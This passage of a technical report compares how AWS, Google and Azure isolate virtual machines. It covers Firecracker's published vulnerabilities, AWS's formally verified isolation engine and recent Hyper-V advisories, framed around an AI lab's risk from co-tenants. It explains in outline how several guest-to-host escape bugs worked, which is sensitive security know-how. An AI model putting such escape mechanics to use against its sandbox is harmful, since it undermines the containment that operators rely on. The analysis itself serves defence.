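The virtual switch is one of several virtualization service providers, the root partition components that handle guests' requests over VMBus. Like the virtual switch, the storage provider runs in the root partition's kernel, so a bug in either can give a guest control of that kernel in a single step. CVE-2021-28476, a serious flaw in the virtual switch, is an example. A bug in Google's monitor would instead leave the attacker in an unprivileged process.

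Hyper-V runs some device code at lower privilege. Each guest has its own worker process, which runs in the root partition's user mode and emulates older hardware such as disk controllers and serial ports. Windows runs the process under an account specific to that guest. An attacker who takes over the process still has to break out of it, much as with QEMU.

The Hyper-V hypervisor also handles guest input. It responds to hypercalls, which are direct requests from a guest's kernel, and to instructions that cause traps. It has the highest privilege, so a bug in it could be as serious as one in KVM. However, it contains none of the network, storage or file system code that surrounds KVM in Linux.

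### A smaller Windows and an offload card

According to Pulapaka's *Azure Host OS* (2023), Azure uses the same hypervisor as Windows Server and Windows on personal computers. The main difference is in the root partition, where Azure runs Cloud Host, an edition of Windows with no graphical interface. Microsoft started from OneCore, the set of components common to every edition of Windows, and added only the few dozen files that Azure's management software needs. The installation image is 280 MB, compared with 3.6 GB for a typical business edition.

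The smaller image removes a lot of potentially faulty code, but most of it is code that a guest could not reach, such as the desktop and the Start menu. The virtual switch and the other service providers are more important targets, and a host that offers virtual devices over VMBus still needs them. Image size is therefore a poor measure of a lab's risk from co-tenants.

Direct device assignment affects what a guest normally uses more. Azure assigns whole GPUs to guests for AI training and inference. For networking and storage, it uses SR-IOV to split a card among guests, as Nitro does. Microsoft's *OpenHCL* describes how Azure Boost, the company's offload system, moves networking and storage work onto specialized hardware. A guest's packets and disk requests can then reach the hardware without passing through the root partition.

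Azure Boost also has a controller that runs Azure's management services, which used to run on the main processors. Microsoft describes this as a hardware barrier between those services and customers' workloads. The controller plays a similar role to AWS's Nitro Controller, but Azure still runs a Windows root partition on the main processors, whereas AWS removed dom0.

The older software networking path also remains, so guests with drivers for the new network hardware can fall back to it if their connection to the hardware fails. This improves reliability, but it may also let a hostile guest send messages to the virtual switch. A bug in the switch could endanger a lab on the same host even if the lab's own traffic never uses it.

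### OpenVMM and OpenHCL

Microsoft has written a newer monitor, OpenVMM, in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C and C++. OpenVMM is open source and runs as much of its device and memory-management code as possible in user mode. It can also split unrelated functions into separate confined processes. Microsoft says it also chose this design to make repairs easier, since engineers can replace user-mode code faster than kernel code.

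OpenVMM can run on a host like any other monitor, but Azure mainly uses it in OpenHCL, which combines OpenVMM with a minimal Linux kernel and runs inside the guest's own virtual machine. Hyper-V can divide a virtual machine into virtual trust levels. OpenHCL runs at a higher level than the customer's operating system, so the customer's kernel can't read or change OpenHCL's memory.

Suppose a customer uses an old disk image with standard Hyper-V drivers but no driver for Azure Boost. The guest operating system sends its usual VMBus disk request. OpenHCL receives the request, translates it into an NVMe command and sends that to the Boost hardware. The customer can use the image unchanged, and the root partition doesn't have to parse the request.

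Running device code in OpenHCL limits what an attacker gains from a bug in that code. A guest that exploits the root partition's storage driver can take over a kernel that serves every guest on the host, whereas one that exploits OpenHCL takes over only a layer inside its own virtual machine. It may be able to steal secrets that OpenHCL holds for that customer, but to reach another customer's virtual machine it still has to attack the hypervisor, the root partition or the Boost hardware.

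OpenHCL takes device parsing out of the software that guests share, but every guest on a server still relies on the same hypervisor, and several can share one Boost device. Microsoft therefore overstates the separation when it writes that each guest's layer "doesn't share anything with the Host or other VMs".

Rust makes memory errors less likely, but it can't ensure that a program checks the right permission or gives a device the right address. OpenHCL's Linux kernel is also mostly written in C. The move to Rust covers only part of Azure's host software. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not rewrite everything quickly, though some critical components already used Rust.

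Microsoft has deployed OpenHCL for several types of guest:

- **Azure Boost guests.** OpenHCL runs in newer sizes that use the Boost hardware. More than 1.5 million virtual machines ran it in a single month, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the open sourcing of OpenHCL*, from October 2024.
- **Trusted Launch guests.** These check their own startup software against tampering. The layer provides a virtual security chip that stores their keys out of reach of the customer's operating system.
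- **Confidential guests.** The processor encrypts their memory against the host, so they can't simply trust the root partition to emulate devices. OpenHCL provides those services from inside the protected area. Azure now offers this generally on Intel processors with TDX, Intel's encryption technology. Support for Arm's version is still in development.

OpenVMM may not have replaced the worker processes and service providers throughout Azure. Microsoft also uses other monitors for some Azure workloads, including the open-source Cloud Hypervisor, which is written in Rust. A lab would have to ask which design the GPU machines it rents use, and which designs possible co-tenants could use on the same host.

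### How the three providers compare

The table shows where each provider runs the code that emulates or serves devices. The privilege column lists what an attacker would control by exploiting a single bug in that code. Azure has several rows because it uses different arrangements for different guests.

| Provider and component | Where it runs | Language | Privilege gained | Public source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
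| AWS: Nitro Card firmware | Processors on the cards | Not given in AWS's design documents | The card, but not the main processors | No |
| Google: custom monitor | User space on the host | Not given in Google's design documents | An unprivileged process | No |
| Google: devices still in KVM | Host's Linux kernel | C | The whole host | Standard KVM is public; Google's production version is not |
| Google: Titanium adapter | Offload card | Not given in Google's design documents | The card, but not the main processors | No |
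| Azure: virtual switch and storage provider | Root partition's kernel | Mostly C and C++ | The root partition, and usually ordinary guests' memory | No |
| Azure: worker process | Root partition's user mode | Mostly C++ | A process with restricted rights | No |
| Azure: OpenHCL | A protected layer inside the guest | Rust, on a Linux kernel mostly in C | That guest's protected layer | Yes |
| Azure: Boost hardware | Offload card | Not given in Microsoft's posts | The card, but not the main processors | No |

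## Firecracker: a minimal monitor and its published bugs

On Nitro, AWS moved device code onto separate cards. For services that run customers' code on demand, it wrote Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor that emulates very few devices. AWS open-sourced Firecracker in 2018, so outsiders can search it for bugs far more easily than they can search Nitro's firmware or Google's monitor.

AWS built Firecracker for services such as Lambda, which runs short programs called functions. AWS needed to put many customers' functions on the same hardware cheaply without weakening isolation (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020). Lambda originally ran functions in containers, which are groups of processes that share a kernel, and gave each customer separate virtual machines to hold them. Giving each function its own QEMU guest would have used too much memory, according to *Firecracker*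 (2020), a blog summary of the paper. The smallest functions need only 128 MB, so one large server might hold 8,000 of them. QEMU adds 131 MB of overhead per guest, while Firecracker adds about 3 MB.

AI labs are most likely to use Firecracker as a sandbox for code that AI agents write or run. AWS's AgentCore service gives each agent session its own Firecracker guest, or microVM (Brooker, *Seven Years of Firecracker*, 2025). *SideKernel* (2026) lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox among companies that also use Firecracker for agents.

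### Few devices and little code

The hosting company Fly.io lists a Firecracker guest's devices in *What Is a Firecracker microVM?*: a network adapter, a disk, a source of random numbers, a serial console, a keyboard controller that handles only reboot and shutdown signals, and vsock, a communication channel to programs on the host. None of these gives the guest a physical GPU, so a lab would normally keep the weights of a large model elsewhere.

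AWS started Firecracker from a branch of crosvm, a Google monitor written in Rust, and removed more than half of the code. In 2020 Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, while QEMU and KVM together had over a million. The talk slides *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Agache et al., 2020) put the reduction from QEMU at 96%. These figures overstate the difference in attack surface, because a typical cloud guest can't reach a large part of QEMU's code.

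Crosvm and Cloud Hypervisor are the closest alternatives to Firecracker. Crosvm can run a device in a separate sandboxed process, so an attacker who exploits its disk code doesn't automatically control its network code. Firecracker runs all of a guest's devices in one process. Cloud Hypervisor supports more hardware than Firecracker, including direct assignment of physical devices, according to Cloud Hypervisor's *Device Model*. This suits it better to GPU work but gives guests more code to attack. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandboxing software, reports a potential escape from Cloud Hypervisor as well (CVE-2026-45782).

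### The jailer and the system-call filter

A small companion program, the jailer, confines each guest's Firecracker process before the guest starts. The project's jailer document, which CoCalc hosts, describes the steps:

1. The jailer prepares a directory that Firecracker will see as the entire file system.
2. It creates a device file for KVM inside the directory and gives ownership to an unprivileged account.
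3. It can place the process in separate namespaces, which hide the host's other processes and network interfaces.
4. It gives up its administrator rights and starts Firecracker in its place.

Firecracker also filters system calls with seccomp, a Linux feature. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) counted 36 permitted calls out of about 350 in version 0.19.1. USENIX's *Musings* (2020) lists 24 calls plus 30 ioctls (commands to a device or kernel component, such as KVM). QEMU needs up to 270 calls. Firecracker can also restrict the arguments to a permitted call, and current versions apply separate filters to different threads.

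An attacker who takes over the monitor therefore has few ways to attack the rest of the host. One is through KVM, which Firecracker must access to run the guest.

### The host kernel is still exposed

Firecracker relies on KVM, so a guest that exploits KVM directly, as in Januscape, bypasses Firecracker's Rust code and jailer. Turning off nested virtualization removes only part of that risk.

KVM also emulates some of the guest's devices. Unixism's *How AWS Firecracker works* (2019) lists two kinds of interrupt controller and a timer that Firecracker leaves to KVM for speed. Honig's team at Google wanted to move one of these, the IOAPIC, out of the kernel. Firecracker's monitor is smaller partly because it leaves this work in the kernel.

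Network traffic is another route into the host kernel. *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) points out that Firecracker passes packets to a virtual network interface there.

Anjali and colleagues measured how much host kernel code ran during processor, memory, network and file-writing tests. The host ran 77,392 different lines of its kernel with Firecracker, and 63,163 when the same tests ran directly on Linux. These were ordinary workloads, and a hostile guest couldn't necessarily control the input to all those lines. The tests didn't include QEMU, so they don't show whether Firecracker uses more or less of the kernel than QEMU does.

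Many cloud customers also run Firecracker inside rented virtual machines, which requires their provider to support nested virtualization. The iximiuz Labs online course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* is on hold because the company turned off nested virtualization after the recent KVM vulnerabilities.

### The five published vulnerabilities

*AI Code Sandboxes*, from June 2026, counts five CVEs in Firecracker's history. Guests could directly exploit two of them to corrupt the monitor's memory.

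| CVE | Published | Faulty part | What triggers it | Worst likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-18960 | December 2019 | vsock | A hostile guest with vsock in use | Code execution in the monitor |
| CVE-2020-16843 | August 2020 | Network device | Heavy incoming traffic | The guest loses its network connection |
| CVE-2020-27174 | October 2020 | Serial console | Rapid input from the host side | Other guests can't get memory |
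| CVE-2026-1386 | January 2026 | Jailer | A local user on the host | Overwritten host files |
| CVE-2026-5747 | April 2026 | PCI transport | An administrator inside a guest | Code execution on the host |

In the 2019 bug, Firecracker incorrectly checked whether a vsock buffer fitted inside the guest's memory. A guest could supply a buffer that ran past the end and read or write the monitor's memory. sandreim's *CVE-2019-18960* (2019), the maintainers' notice, puts the readable area at 64 KiB and the writable area at a few hundred KiB to a few MiB. The usual result was a crash, but the maintainers couldn't rule out code execution. Only versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 had the bug, and triggering it required both the guest and the host to be using vsock.

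In 2022, researchers at the security company Grapl tried to exploit it. They kept hitting guard pages, deliberately inaccessible areas of memory that crash a program when it touches them, according to a reply to the original notice (Solar Designer, 2022). The researchers couldn't identify where some of these pages came from, so their failure doesn't show that every host would have been protected.

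The two 2020 bugs threatened availability rather than secrecy. *CVE-2020-16843* (Iorga, 2020) describes how a guest's incoming traffic could stop permanently if queues on both sides filled up. This was hard to cause with TCP, which most internet connections use, because TCP slows down when a network is congested. *CVE-2020-27174* (Iordache, 2020) reports that the serial console could store unlimited input. Operators were at risk if they let untrusted users send input to the console from outside the guest, and other guests could be affected if the operator had set no memory limit on the process. The guest's own output couldn't trigger the bug.

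CVE-2026-1386 was a bug in the jailer, which copies a file at startup into the directory it is preparing. An attacker could plant a symbolic link there, a file that redirects to another location. If the jailer was running with administrator rights, it would follow the link and overwrite a host file of the attacker's choice. OSV's *CVE-2026-1386* specifies that the attacker needs an account on the host and write access to the jail's directories. *AI Code Sandboxes* calls this an escape-class bug, but a guest couldn't exploit it without first gaining that access to the host.

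The list of five leaves out bugs in the libraries Firecracker uses. In early 2024, the Linux distribution Fedora patched its Firecracker package for CVE-2023-50711, a flaw in the shared Rust library vmm-sys-util, according to LinuxSecurity (2024).

### CVE-2026-5747, step by step

A virtio device needs a "transport", a way for the guest to find and configure it. Firecracker originally supported only MMIO, which gives each device a block of control registers at a particular memory address. In August 2025, version 1.13.0 added PCI, the bus that ordinary computers use for add-in devices. According to NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.13.0*, PCI is off unless the operator starts Firecracker with `--enable-pci`.

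Under either transport, the guest is supposed to set up a device in a fixed order:

1. The guest's driver and the device agree on which features to use.
2. The driver chooses the size and memory addresses of the queues that will carry its requests.
3. The driver reports that it is ready, and the monitor activates the device.
4. The queue settings stay fixed until the driver resets the device.

Firecracker's MMIO code enforced this order, but its PCI code did not. A guest with root access (full administrator rights) could activate a device and then change its queue settings, which could make the monitor write outside the memory it was supposed to use. MITRE's *Out-of-bounds Write in Firecracker virtio-pci Transport* (2026) also lists division by zero as a weakness, probably because a guest could change a queue's size to zero after activation.

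Crashing the monitor was the easiest result to achieve. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) says that executing code on the host also required something more, such as a custom guest kernel or particular settings for snapshots, which are saved copies of a running guest. Customers who administer their own guests already have the root access an attacker needs. A custom kernel may be harder to arrange, because the company running Firecracker can choose the guest's kernel.

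The AI company Anthropic reported the bug, and AWS published its advisory and fixes on April 7, 2026. The bug scored 7.5 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.7 under CVSS 4. On April 8, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation.

The repaired PCI code rejects queue changes made at the wrong stage, prevents a device from being set up again after a failed reset, and marks a device as needing a reset if activation fails, according to NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.14.4*. Operators could also remove the risk by going back to MMIO, though AWS warned that this might slow input and output.

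### Did adding PCI enlarge the attack surface?

The 2020 slides listed the absence of PCI as one of Firecracker's simplifications. AWS added PCI support five years later, but the new code lacked a check that the old code already had. Users who enabled PCI were exposed for more than seven months before the fix. PCI is off by default, so users who kept the default settings had no urgent need to patch this bug.

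Firecracker's main acknowledged weakness in 2020 was slow disk access. It managed about 13,000 disk operations per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. The need for faster input and output was a practical reason to add PCI, and it gives operators a reason to enable it, but each such feature makes the monitor less minimal. In June 2026, version 1.16.0 added a preview of connecting and disconnecting PCI devices while a guest runs, according to NewReleases' *Firecracker v1.16.0*.

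The count of five CVEs understates how many faults guests could reach, because the release that fixed CVE-2026-5747 also fixed guest-triggerable bugs that had no CVE. A guest could make the random-number device allocate too much host memory, or send an oversized request that temporarily stalled the monitor. Another bug could leave a guest with access to memory that Firecracker treated as freed.

### What Rust and the jailer prevented

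A monitor must read and write guest memory at addresses the guest supplies. Rust's compiler can't check whether those addresses are valid, so programmers put some of this work in blocks marked "unsafe" and write the checks themselves. One of these checks was wrong in 2019. In 2026 the PCI code let a guest change settings after activation. The other three bugs were a stalled queue, an unlimited buffer and an insecure file copy, which neither Rust nor any similar language would have prevented.

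Rust probably prevented other memory errors in the rest of the code, but the list of published bugs can't show how many. Firecracker is also much smaller than QEMU, so its short list can't be credited to Rust alone.

If set up as AWS recommends, the jailer would have limited what an attacker gained from either memory bug. The attacker would normally have needed a second bug to reach a co-tenant's memory, as with a confined QEMU process. *AI Code Sandboxes* found no demonstration of full code execution on the host through either 2026 bug, so there is little practical evidence of how well the jailer contains an attacker. The jailer also adds trusted code that starts with administrator rights, which made its file-copying bug dangerous.

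### What operators had to do

AWS said neither 2026 bug affected its services. For the jailer bug, AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that AWS already restricted access to the host and the jailer's folder. For CVE-2026-5747, AWS stated only that "No AWS service is affected". Its services may have had PCI turned off, or AWS may have patched them before publishing the advisory. If AWS patched them, customers had been exposed for a time.

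To protect themselves from the jailer bug, other operators had to upgrade to version 1.13.2 or 1.14.1, or restrict the jail's folder to trusted users. For the PCI bug, they had to upgrade to version 1.14.4 or 1.15.1, or turn PCI off. Companies with their own modified versions of Firecracker had to add the fixes themselves. An AI lab that rents sandboxes from such a company depends on it to do this promptly.

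Installing a new version doesn't fix guests that are already running, because each keeps its old monitor process. AgentCore destroys each microVM when its session ends, after at most eight hours. An operator with a similar limit could install a patched monitor, start all new sessions on it, and wait about eight hours for the old ones to end. It could also empty a host for a kernel update without interrupting any sessions. Neither approach would work for a training run that lasts for weeks.

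## The machine-checked proof of AWS's isolation engine

Firecracker's small size left fewer places for bugs, but guests could still exploit two bugs to corrupt the monitor's memory. Testing and review can miss mistakes even in a short program, because nobody can try every input in every situation. For its newest servers, AWS wrote the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component small enough to prove correct. It takes over the Nitro Hypervisor's job of keeping guests apart.

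AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and released it in June 2026 with the M9g and M9gd instance types, which use its 192-core Graviton5 processor. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026) calls the engine the first formally verified hypervisor isolation in a production cloud. Formal verification means writing a mathematical description of what a program should do, then proving that the program always does it. AWS used a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof against the laws of logic.

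### A separation kernel under the hypervisor

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that AWS moved the Nitro Hypervisor's isolation work into a separation kernel. AWS did not try to verify the whole hypervisor because it also handles business logic and AWS-specific features, and its developers did not design it for verification. John Rushby coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981 for a minimal piece of system software that divides a computer into isolated compartments. The kernel only enforces the boundaries, while other software decides how to allocate resources.

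The engine is a Rust program that runs beneath the Nitro Hypervisor. According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), its most important power is control of the second-stage page tables. It also controls access to guests' processor registers and devices. The Nitro Hypervisor still creates and schedules guests, moves them between servers and allocates resources. But it now has less privilege and must send the engine a request for any operation that touches a guest's state.

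KVM Forum's *pKVM deep dive* (2022) describes a similar demotion in protected KVM, a public design for Arm processors. When the machine starts, a small trusted part keeps the processor's hypervisor privilege level, and the rest of the Linux kernel drops to a lower one. The trusted part gives the demoted kernel a second-stage page table and removes its own memory from that table, so the kernel can't address that memory and can communicate with the trusted part only through hypercalls. AWS's implementation may differ in detail, but it also needs some barrier of this kind between the engine and the hypervisor.

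AWS still runs the KVM-based Nitro Hypervisor above the isolation engine, but any KVM code that remains there no longer has direct access to guests' memory. InfoQ's *AWS Introduces Fifth-Generation Graviton Processor with M9g Instances* quotes Mohamed Mediouni, an AWS engineer, calling the engine "in practice, a replacement to KVM", which slightly overstates the change.

### Giving a memory page to a guest

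Suppose an AI lab starts a guest on a Graviton5 server that also runs another customer's guest, and the lab's guest needs memory. In its articles, AWS describes how the hypervisor and the engine divide the work of providing it, and states that the engine always erases guest memory before reuse. The checks below are inferences about what the engine must do to keep guests apart.

1. The Nitro Hypervisor picks a free page of physical memory and the address at which the lab's guest should see it.
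2. The hypervisor sends both values to the engine in a hypercall. It cannot write the page-table entry itself.
3. The engine checks that the guest exists, that the page doesn't belong to another guest or to the engine, and that the address is free.
4. If a check fails, the engine returns an error code and changes nothing else.
5. If every check passes, the engine records the lab's guest as the page's owner, takes away the hypervisor's access to the page, and writes the entry into the guest's second-stage table.
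6. When the lab's guest shuts down, the hypervisor requests the page back. The engine erases it before another guest can use it.

Amazon Science gives the exact rule for a simpler request, PSCI_CPU_ON, which a guest uses to turn on one of its virtual processors. A virtual processor that mistakenly tries to turn itself on must already be running, so the specification requires the engine to return the error code AlreadyOn and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The proof would fail if the engine returned the right code but also altered unrelated memory.

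Suppose the co-tenant exploits a bug to take over the Nitro Hypervisor. On an older Nitro server, the attacker could add the lab's pages to their own guest's page table and read the model weights. On a Graviton5 server, the attacker would have to request that change from the engine, which would reject it because the pages belong to the lab. The attacker could request the pages back first, but the engine would erase them before handing them over.

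The attacker could still use the hypervisor to stop the lab's guest, since the hypervisor decides when guests run, or to attack the engine with malformed requests. But stealing weights from memory would now require a second bug, in the engine itself, so a bug in the hypervisor alone is much less urgent to patch for a lab that mainly fears theft.

### What AWS proved

| Property | In plain words | More exactly |
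|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Each request does what AWS specified | If a request's starting conditions hold, the code always finishes and leaves the system in the specified state |
| Memory safety | The engine uses only the memory it should | No buffer overflows, null-pointer dereferences or out-of-bounds accesses |
| No runtime errors | The engine never halts because of its own mistake | No operation that would stop a Rust program, such as unwrapping an empty value |
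| Integrity | One guest's activity can't alter another guest's data | An operation on one guest leaves the private state of every other guest unchanged |
| Confidentiality | Nobody learns a guest's secrets from what the engine does | If two system states look the same to an observer before a step, they look the same after it, apart from information the guest is allowed to release |

AWS proved total correctness, a strong form of functional correctness that requires a program to reach its specified state. Memory safety and the absence of runtime errors follow from this, because a program that crashes or runs forever doesn't reach that state.

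A proof of functional correctness shows that code matches its specification, so it can miss errors in the specification itself. In Firecracker's 2026 bug, the PCI code let guests change a device's queue settings too late. If a specification allowed the same thing, the faulty code could match it. To guard against such errors, AWS also proves confidentiality and integrity for a high-level specification of the engine. A further proof links this specification to the detailed one. A rule that let one guest read another's private memory would make the confidentiality proof fail, even if the code followed that rule exactly.

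### Noninterference with two guests

The confidentiality theorem uses noninterference, which compares two imaginary versions of the same server. The lab's guest has a secret number in its memory, which is 7 in the first version and 9 in the second. Everything else is the same, including the state of the co-tenant's guest. The co-tenant can't tell which version they are in.

The lab's guest then shuts down, and the hypervisor gives the guest's old page to the co-tenant. If the engine erases the page, the co-tenant finds zeros in both versions and still can't tell them apart. If the engine doesn't erase it, the co-tenant finds 7 in one version and 9 in the other, so the engine has leaked the secret.

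The same test catches leaks that don't copy the secret itself. Suppose the engine returned one error code to the co-tenant when the lab's number was above 8 and another when it wasn't. The co-tenant would never see the number but would learn whether it was above 8. Amazon Science gives a similar example, in which a program sets a public register to 1 depending on the value of a private register.

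The notation s ≈ t means that an observer cannot distinguish states s and t. The theorem has this form: if s ≈ t, and the same step turns s into s′ and t into t′, then s′ ≈ t′. If this holds for every possible step, it also holds for any sequence of steps, so an attacker gains nothing by combining requests in an unusual order.

Real guests also release information on purpose, for example by sending a network packet, so the theorem allows certain "declassification" flows out of a guest. The theorem is stronger when it allows fewer of these flows and when the imaginary observer can see more, since the engine must hide guests' secrets from that observer. Chong and Dockins, two members of the proof team, describe their definition of the observer as "expansive" in their talk *Nitro Isolation Engine*.

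### From Rust code to a theorem

The team wrote the engine in μRust ("micro Rust"), a subset of Rust that leaves out features that are hard to reason about, such as traits and dynamic dispatch. They then defined the meaning of each μRust operation in the logic of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, so they could use it to reason about the program.

Each function has a contract with a precondition, which must hold before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterward. The team wrote these contracts in separation logic, a notation for programs that manipulate memory directly. To check a contract, the proof works backward from the postcondition to find the weakest precondition, the least demanding starting condition that guarantees it. For instance, adding two 8-bit numbers x and y without overflow requires x + y to be at most 255. The team must then show that the contract's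 precondition guarantees the weakest precondition.

Several processor cores can send the engine requests at the same time, which makes the proof harder. Without locks, two cores might both read a page as free and give it to different guests. Mulligan reports that the team proved the engine's locks and other coordination code correct with two tools, Iris and Verus. Amazon Science plans to explain in future articles how the team reasons about concurrent code.

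AWS also tests the engine. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* explains that the team generated runnable code from its specifications and used it to check that the real system meets them. These tests can find errors in the team's assumptions, which a proof does not check.

### The size of the proof and the comparison with seL4

The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 by the June 2026 release. Descriptions of the processor, the code and the desired properties take up much of that, so the total doesn't measure how much software AWS verified. An ordinary laptop could check the December version in half an hour.

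AWS compares the project with seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs). The seL4 developers also used Isabelle/HOL, and their proof had about 250,000 lines when they announced it and is now much longer. They have observed no bugs in the verified code, according to Amazon Science, although they still test the unverified parts and some assumptions. This record is encouraging for AWS, whose engine has been in general use only since June.

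Some of seL4's proofs go further than AWS's. In certain configurations, seL4's developers have proved that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies, so they don't have to trust the compiler. They have also proved availability for some configurations, meaning one application cannot interfere with another's access to resources. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the company Proofcraft has finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, the processor family that includes Graviton5.

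Researchers had already verified hypervisors, and Mulligan credits projects such as CertiKOS and SeKVM as inspirations. AWS's achievement is applying formal verification to a commercial cloud. Its phrase "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor" needs qualifying, because the proof covers the isolation engine but not the Nitro Hypervisor above it.

### Parts of the engine without a proof

Mulligan announced in 2025 that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe narrower coverage. The proof covers the main hypercalls for managing virtual machines, guest power management, various utility hypercalls, and some of the code that handles aborts (Arm's name for faults such as a guest's use of an address with no valid translation). It does not yet cover management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller.

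Both omissions involve code that can be dangerous. Honig's team at Google found a bug in KVM's emulated interrupt controller that let guests read host memory. Rust's automatic checks would normally stop the same mistake from leaking data, but the engine might halt instead, which could stop every guest on the server.

PCI device management may matter more to an AI lab. Many AI accelerators and the Nitro Cards are PCI devices, and a mistake in assigning one could let the guest that controls it read another guest's memory. The engine is also a single program, so a bug in its unproved code might corrupt the page tables that the proved code relies on. AWS plans to extend the proof to both areas.

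### Assumptions and threats outside the proof

Saidi says the proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, and refers readers to an AWS white paper for more detail. The proof is about the engine's source code, but the processor runs machine code, so a compiler bug could remove a check that the source contains. The proof also uses a mathematical model of the Graviton5 architecture, and a chip that behaves differently from the model could break isolation without contradicting the theorem.

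The proof may not cover timing leaks, in which a guest could infer another guest's secrets from small changes in how long its own operations take. The confidentiality theorem compares system states, so it can rule out these leaks only if the model's states include timing, and AWS doesn't claim that they do in its summaries of the proof. AWS relies on hardware allocation for much of its protection against timing leaks. It dedicates processor cores to each guest, so guests don't share the two levels of cache that belong to a core.

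The proof does not cover the firmware on the Nitro Cards either, so the risk to files passing through the storage card remains. An attacker who took over the Nitro Controller might also be able to start the server with an altered engine, which the proof would not cover.

AWS doesn't list availability among the proved properties. It has proved that the verified requests always finish, so they can't cause an endless loop in the engine. But the hypervisor still controls scheduling, and an attacker who took it over could interrupt a lab's work until AWS noticed the problem and repaired the server.

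### Access for outside reviewers

At the June release, Saidi wrote that AWS planned to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Isabelle/HOL checks each logical step for reviewers, but they would still need to read the specifications, the permitted information flows and the processor model, because a mistake in any of these could make a valid theorem less useful than it appears.

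In 2025, AWS open-sourced part of the work, AutoCorrode, its general tools for reasoning about μRust. PLDI (2026), a programming-languages conference, scheduled a tutorial in which attendees would practice on examples from the engine. Specialists can use these to study the method, but they need the complete proof to judge whether AWS applied it properly.

### Which machines have the engine

The engine is available only on Graviton5 instances, where it is always on. Servers with Intel or AMD main processors still depend on the older, unverified arrangement, although Wilson describes the AWS white paper as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads".

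M9g and M9gd, the first instance types with the engine, are general-purpose machines without AI accelerators. AWS promotes Graviton5 for AI agents and for keeping accelerators supplied with work, but it names no accelerator instance with the engine in its launch articles. A lab that rents accelerators would have to check whether the server's main processor is a Graviton5. If it isn't, the proof doesn't cover model weights in that server's memory.

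The engine could still help a lab protect the ordinary servers where it prepares data or stores passwords and keys. A lab that moved this work to M9g instances would gain the verified engine. It would also avoid co-tenants who use nested virtualization, because AWS's list of instance types that support the feature includes no Graviton5 types. The lab would first have to check that its software runs on Arm.

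## What published advisories show about each provider's hosts

AWS's proof covers one component on one family of servers. For other hosts, most public evidence about flaws comes from advisories, the notices that vendors publish about vulnerabilities they have fixed or are fixing. A vulnerability in an advisory usually has a public identifier, called a CVE, and a severity rating from 0 to 10, called a CVSS score.

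In 2025 and 2026 Microsoft issued at least 30 CVEs for Hyper-V. In the summer of 2026 Google published two bulletins about escapes through KVM on its hosts. AWS appears never to have issued a CVE for an escape from the Nitro Hypervisor. These numbers can't be used to rank the three designs, because each company ships different software and decides for itself what to publish.

### Microsoft's labels and the real effects

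Microsoft labels 15 of the 30 Hyper-V flaws "elevation of privilege" in their titles, eight "remote code execution", four "information disclosure" and three "denial of service". An AI lab mainly wants to know whether a co-tenant could use a flaw to reach the host, which it can't tell from these titles. "Elevation of privilege" can mean that a guest takes over the host, or that an ordinary user becomes administrator of their own machine. Microsoft explains in *CVE-2026-45607 Windows Hyper-V Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* that "remote" refers to the attacker's location and that the attack itself runs locally.

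The table sorts 12 of the flaws by what an attacker could probably do with them.

| CVE | Microsoft's label | CVSS | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-57092 | Elevation of privilege | 9.9 | Guest to host |
| CVE-2026-40402 | Elevation of privilege | 9.3 | Guest to host, usually just a crash |
| CVE-2026-45607 | Remote code execution | 8.4 | Guest to host |
| CVE-2026-45641 | Remote code execution | 8.4, later 7.8 | Guest to host |
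| CVE-2026-47652 | Remote code execution | 8.2 | Guest to host |
| CVE-2026-50680 | Elevation of privilege | 8.2 | Unclear, possibly guest to host |
| CVE-2025-21333, CVE-2025-21334, CVE-2025-21335 | Elevation of privilege | 7.8 each | Local privilege gain on the host |
| CVE-2026-21244 | Remote code execution | 7.3 | Local code execution |
| CVE-2026-54129 | Elevation of privilege | 7.0 | Privilege gain inside the guest |
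| CVE-2026-50485 | Denial of service | 4.5 | Denial of service |

### Flaws that let a guest reach the host

CVE-2026-57092 is a flaw in the virtual switch, which runs in the root partition's kernel. Action1, which sells patching software, explains in *CVE-2026-57092* that a guest could send a crafted request that made the host use memory it had already released. This could crash the host or let the attacker take it over. Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports, describes the result as full host compromise in *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) and notes that no Microsoft flaw scored higher that month. When Microsoft released the fix, it knew of no attacks and rated exploitation "less likely".

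The virtual switch also contained CVE-2021-28476, so this is at least its second serious flaw in five years. A search of Microsoft's July titles for "Hyper-V" would have missed the July flaw, because its title uses only the name "VMSwitch".

CVE-2026-40402, fixed in May 2026, let a guest make the host's kernel read from an address the guest chose. According to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-40402 Windows Hyper-V Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, the guest doesn't receive the contents, so an attacker couldn't use it to read a co-tenant's model weights directly. In most cases the address has no memory behind it and the host crashes. But some addresses belong to the control registers of physical devices, and reading one may have side effects on the device. Microsoft warns that these could compromise the host.

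CVE-2026-45607 is more dangerous for a lab that fears theft. A guest could send crafted file requests to its virtual hardware and might then run code on the host. Action1's *CVE-2026-45641* describes the same method of attack for a second flaw, which Microsoft fixed on the same day in June.

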